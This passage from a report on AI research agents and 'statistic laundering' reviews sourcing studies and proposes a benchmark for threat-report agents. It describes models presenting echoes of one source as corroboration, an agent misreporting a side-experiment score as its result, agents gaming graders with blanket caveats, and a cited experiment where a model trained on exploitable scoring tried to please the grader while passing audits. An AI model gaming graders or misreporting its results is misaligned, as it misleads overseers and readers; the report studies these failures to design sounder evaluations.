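5. It describes the agreement or disagreement accurately.
6. It weighs conflicting sources sensibly.

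An answer that passes every applicable test gets a 7. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to assign these labels, then used it to reward another model that wrote answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Much of that gain came from learning to cite at all. The number of answers that failed the first test fell from 186 to 20. The model improved only modestly on the third test, independence. Of the answers that reached that test, 43 per cent failed it before training and 35 per cent afterwards, though the number of failures rose from 123 to 172 because more answers reached it. The search results were fixed, so the model could not learn to look for a statistic's origin.

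When a figure has only one source, the scale can score an honest report below one that cites echoes of that source. The report with five echoes of the Harrow Mail survey fails the third test, while the honest report, which relies on one origin that the agent opened, fails the second. Since the reward is (label − 1)/6, the report with the echoes gets a reward of 0.33 and the honest report gets 0.17. A developer who used this scale for threat reports would need an exception for answers that openly rely on the only origin available.

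Zhao and colleagues have a way to detect a related problem. If all the pages in the search results share one origin, no truthful answer can score above 3, which they call the "honest ceiling". A higher score means that the judge made a mistake or that the model has learned to present copies of one source as corroboration.

### A solver and a grader that develop together

A developer can also improve an agent without retraining its model, by rewriting its instructions. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) does this for two agents, a solver that answers questions and a grader that scores and criticises the answers. A third agent studies the results and revises the grader's instructions in one round and the solver's in the next. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and started with no instructions for the financial questions described here.

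The financial questions required web searches and citations. The solver's score rose from 92.8 to 96.5, while two methods that kept the grader fixed reached 94.0 and 94.4. Gao and colleagues also gave the grader pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse one looked better on the surface. The grader's agreement with the benchmark's evaluator rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When the solver stayed fixed, the grader reached only 68.8 per cent, perhaps because it was not exposed to new kinds of mistake.

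The instructions that emerged include much of what a threat analyst would want. The solver should prefer primary sources, look for a readable version if the first won't open, and name any secondary source it has to use. It must not cite a page it hasn't read, and it should list the figures it needs before writing. The grader should not reward the number of citations, and it should deduct much less for a sound source whose text the system failed to capture than for a weak source.

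But the rule on corroboration allows the solver to call a figure corroborated when "more than one page whose text you retrieved" contains it. Five retrieved pages that all repeat a figure from the same source would satisfy that. The rule may do little harm in finance, where companies publish their own accounts and a newswire copy of an earnings release is usually accurate. For threat statistics, it should require separate origins.

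The improvement in the solver's score can't be credited to the sourcing rules alone, because the score averages seven criteria and the instructions also cover arithmetic, completeness and layout. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the benchmarks' evaluators rather than human judges.

### Why an agent's own experiments are easier to check

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Google that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The agent attaches a tag to every sentence containing a number, identifying a line in the experiment's log. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log and accepts a difference of up to 5 per cent.

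In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1 per cent) matched. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking program, which, for example, treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. Meng and colleagues found at most four genuine mismatches.

This works because the results originate in a log that the system wrote itself. The system can find the line that holds each result and run the experiment again. A research agent that finds "61% of companies" on the web has no such log and can't repeat Harrow Mail's survey. It could tag the sentence with a line from a saved web page, but that would only confirm that it had copied the number correctly. It wouldn't reveal the change from "suspect" to "suffered", since the number stays the same.

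Even for experiments, a matching number can mislead. Meng and colleagues also checked papers by four other systems. In one paper, the agent reported a real score of 25.39 from a side experiment, although the solution it submitted scored 22.79. Another paper described a cost as a score to maximise, which made the worst result look like the best. The 5 per cent tolerance would be too loose for threat reports, because it would treat the ransomware figures of 80.83 per cent for 2024 and 84 per cent for 2026 as the same number.

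### Why a test needs matched controls

A test made up only of bad statistics would give full marks to an agent that doubts everything. Jiao and colleagues show how much difference matched controls make in LaunderBench's labelling test, where 20 models read the pages for a claim and labelled its sourcing. A program compared the labels with an answer key, so the test needed no judge. They combined the two results as

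discrimination = share of weak origins recognised + share of sound controls recognised − 1.

A model that gives every claim the same label scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Weak origins recognised (of 100) | Sound controls recognised (of 96) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 96 | 0.90 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 98 | 54 | 0.54 |
| Gemma2-9B | 95 | 34 | 0.30 |
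| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 96 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

Mistral-7B would tie with Haiku for first place without the controls, but with them it does no better than a program that prints "weak" every time. Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same discrimination, but Gemma2-9B answers "weak" too often and GPT-4o-mini not often enough. A developer therefore needs both columns as well as the combined score.

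A model's labels also don't predict how it will write about a claim. Mistral-7B labelled every weak origin as weak, but when it answered questions from the same pages, it presented 72 of the 100 weak claims as established. The reasoning model o4-mini labelled everything correctly and still laundered 32 claims. A test of research agents should therefore score the finished report.

The controls can be contentious. The Claude models accepted between 79 and 100 per cent of the controls that Claude Opus had written, but only 40 to 57 per cent of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference disappeared under a plainer prompt. Using controls from several authors and more than one prompt would help to separate an agent's judgement from the effects of authorship and wording.

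### A proposed test for threat reports

No published test seems to measure statistic laundering in threat reports. The following proposal combines four groups of figures.

| Group | Example | What a good report does |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie statistics | 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack | Omits the figure or explains that nobody can support it |
| Withdrawn papers | AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Mentions the withdrawal and what the paper counted |
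| Fresh fictional figures | An invented vendor's survey, with several echoes | Finds the survey and describes its sample |
| Sound vendor figures | Attacks blocked in a stated period, with a definition and the number of customers | Reports the figure and names the vendor |

The agent would receive an ordinary assignment, such as the hospital group's question about phishing, with no hint that the test concerns sources. It would search a stored collection of pages instead of the live web, so that every agent gets the same test and the fictional figures stay off the internet, where somebody might quote them.

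Each fictional statistic should come in three versions with the same claim and similar pages. In the first, several pages repeat a statistic from a poor survey. In the second, they repeat one from a single well-described survey. In the third, two companies have measured the same thing independently. The second version is important because security teams often have to act on one good source.

The original sources should read like real vendor reports, with charts and confident wording, so that an agent can't pass by spotting an author who admits to guessing. Some chains should also be long. In another of Jiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had to use a list of who had told whom to distinguish first-hand reports from hearsay. It recognised hearsay 65 per cent of the time when the news had passed through one intermediary, but only 25 per cent at the end of the longest chains.

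The test would produce four scores:

- *Origin reached* is the share of figures for which the agent opened the origin or, where none exists, correctly reported a dead end.
- *Caveats kept* is the share of the important details that survive in the report: who was in the sample, the period, the definition and who paid.
- *Independent sources counted* is the share of figures for which the agent gave the right number of origins.
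- *Sound figures accepted* is the share of controls that the agent reported without unjustified doubt.

For example, "61% of companies have suffered AI-driven phishing attacks" keeps none of the four details, while the sentence about the 212 IT managers surveyed by Harrow Mail in March 2023 keeps them all. The four scores should stay separate, because an average could hide the failure of an agent that keeps every caveat but rejects every sound figure.

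The test also needs enough figures to measure the error rate precisely. An agent that makes no mistakes on 100 figures could still have a true error rate of nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 20 figures, the rate could be as high as 16 per cent. There are probably fewer than 100 well-documented zombie statistics about cybersecurity, so most of the figures would have to be fictional. The real ones would show whether the results carry over to the material that agents encounter in practice.

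### How an agent could pass for the wrong reasons

An agent may have memorised the debunkings. It could reject the 60 per cent figure because it learned about Nextgov's investigation in training, and then accept the next unsupported number it finds. Testers can detect this by asking about each figure with the search tool switched off, and by comparing the agent's scores on real and fictional figures.

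A model can sometimes reproduce even fictional figures from memory. When Jiao and colleagues asked models to guess the invented answers without seeing any pages, Claude Opus reproduced three values that it had made up when writing the scenarios, so a model should not take a test that it wrote. Testers should also search for anything similar to each invented company before using it, as Naboulsi did for invented papers and court cases. Once a test is public, an agent with web access might find the answers, so part of the test should be kept secret.

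The grader may make the same mistakes as the agent. If it treats five repetitions of one statistic as corroboration, it will mark a laundered claim as well supported, and training against it will reinforce the mistake. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in LaunderBench's main test, agreed with two stronger judges on about 98 per cent of answers, but it counted 53 laundered answers from Qwen3-30B where the stronger judges counted 64 and 67. An answer key avoids some of these errors, because a program can check whether the agent opened the planted survey and gave the right sample size. People should review a sample of the remaining judgements.

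Graders that search the web can also change over time. Naboulsi's grader became worse at confirming genuine works during the study, which made the models look less honest than they were. Using stored pages instead of live search prevents this.

LaunderBench doesn't cover missing links between pages, which are harder to deal with. The test should include some chains with all their links, some with only a name or date as a clue, and some with no clue at all. In the last group, the right answer is that the number of independent sources is unknown, and an agent that guesses the number correctly shouldn't get credit.

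Finally, an agent could learn only to appear careful. If training rewards any expression of doubt, the easiest strategy is to add "this figure could not be independently verified" to every number. The sound controls would expose that, but an agent might still learn to use the phrase whenever a page looks like a vendor's blog. Testers should therefore accept a doubt only if its stated reason, such as an undisclosed sample, matches the answer key. They should also use a different grader for the final test than for training. Naboulsi cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model on tasks with exploitable scoring. The model showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27 per cent of episodes, yet standard audits found it as well behaved as before.

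### What developers publish

AI companies have published little about how their research agents learn to choose sources. Anthropic has described developing its multi-agent research system, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes the relevant passage on his blog. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, which produce pages to attract search traffic, over authoritative sources such as academic papers that ranked lower in search results. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions "helped resolve this issue", but the passage doesn't include a measurement of the improvement.

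According to *multi agent research system*, an unofficial summary of the same account, Anthropic started with about 20 test questions and used a language model to score the answers. The criteria were factual accuracy, citation correctness, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Source quality is a useful criterion, but the list doesn't include whether sources are independent. An agent could raise its source quality score by replacing five content farms with five respected newspapers that all repeat one press release.

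Researchers at Microsoft and Google give more detail in *DUET* and *ScientistOne*, including the full instructions for DUET's financial agents, but neither paper measures how often an agent reaches the original source of a web statistic. Zhao and colleagues' audit of Yuanbao is the closest thing to a public measurement from a service in use. Other developers could repeat the audit with their own logs, which show both the pages an agent cited and the pages it opened but did not cite.
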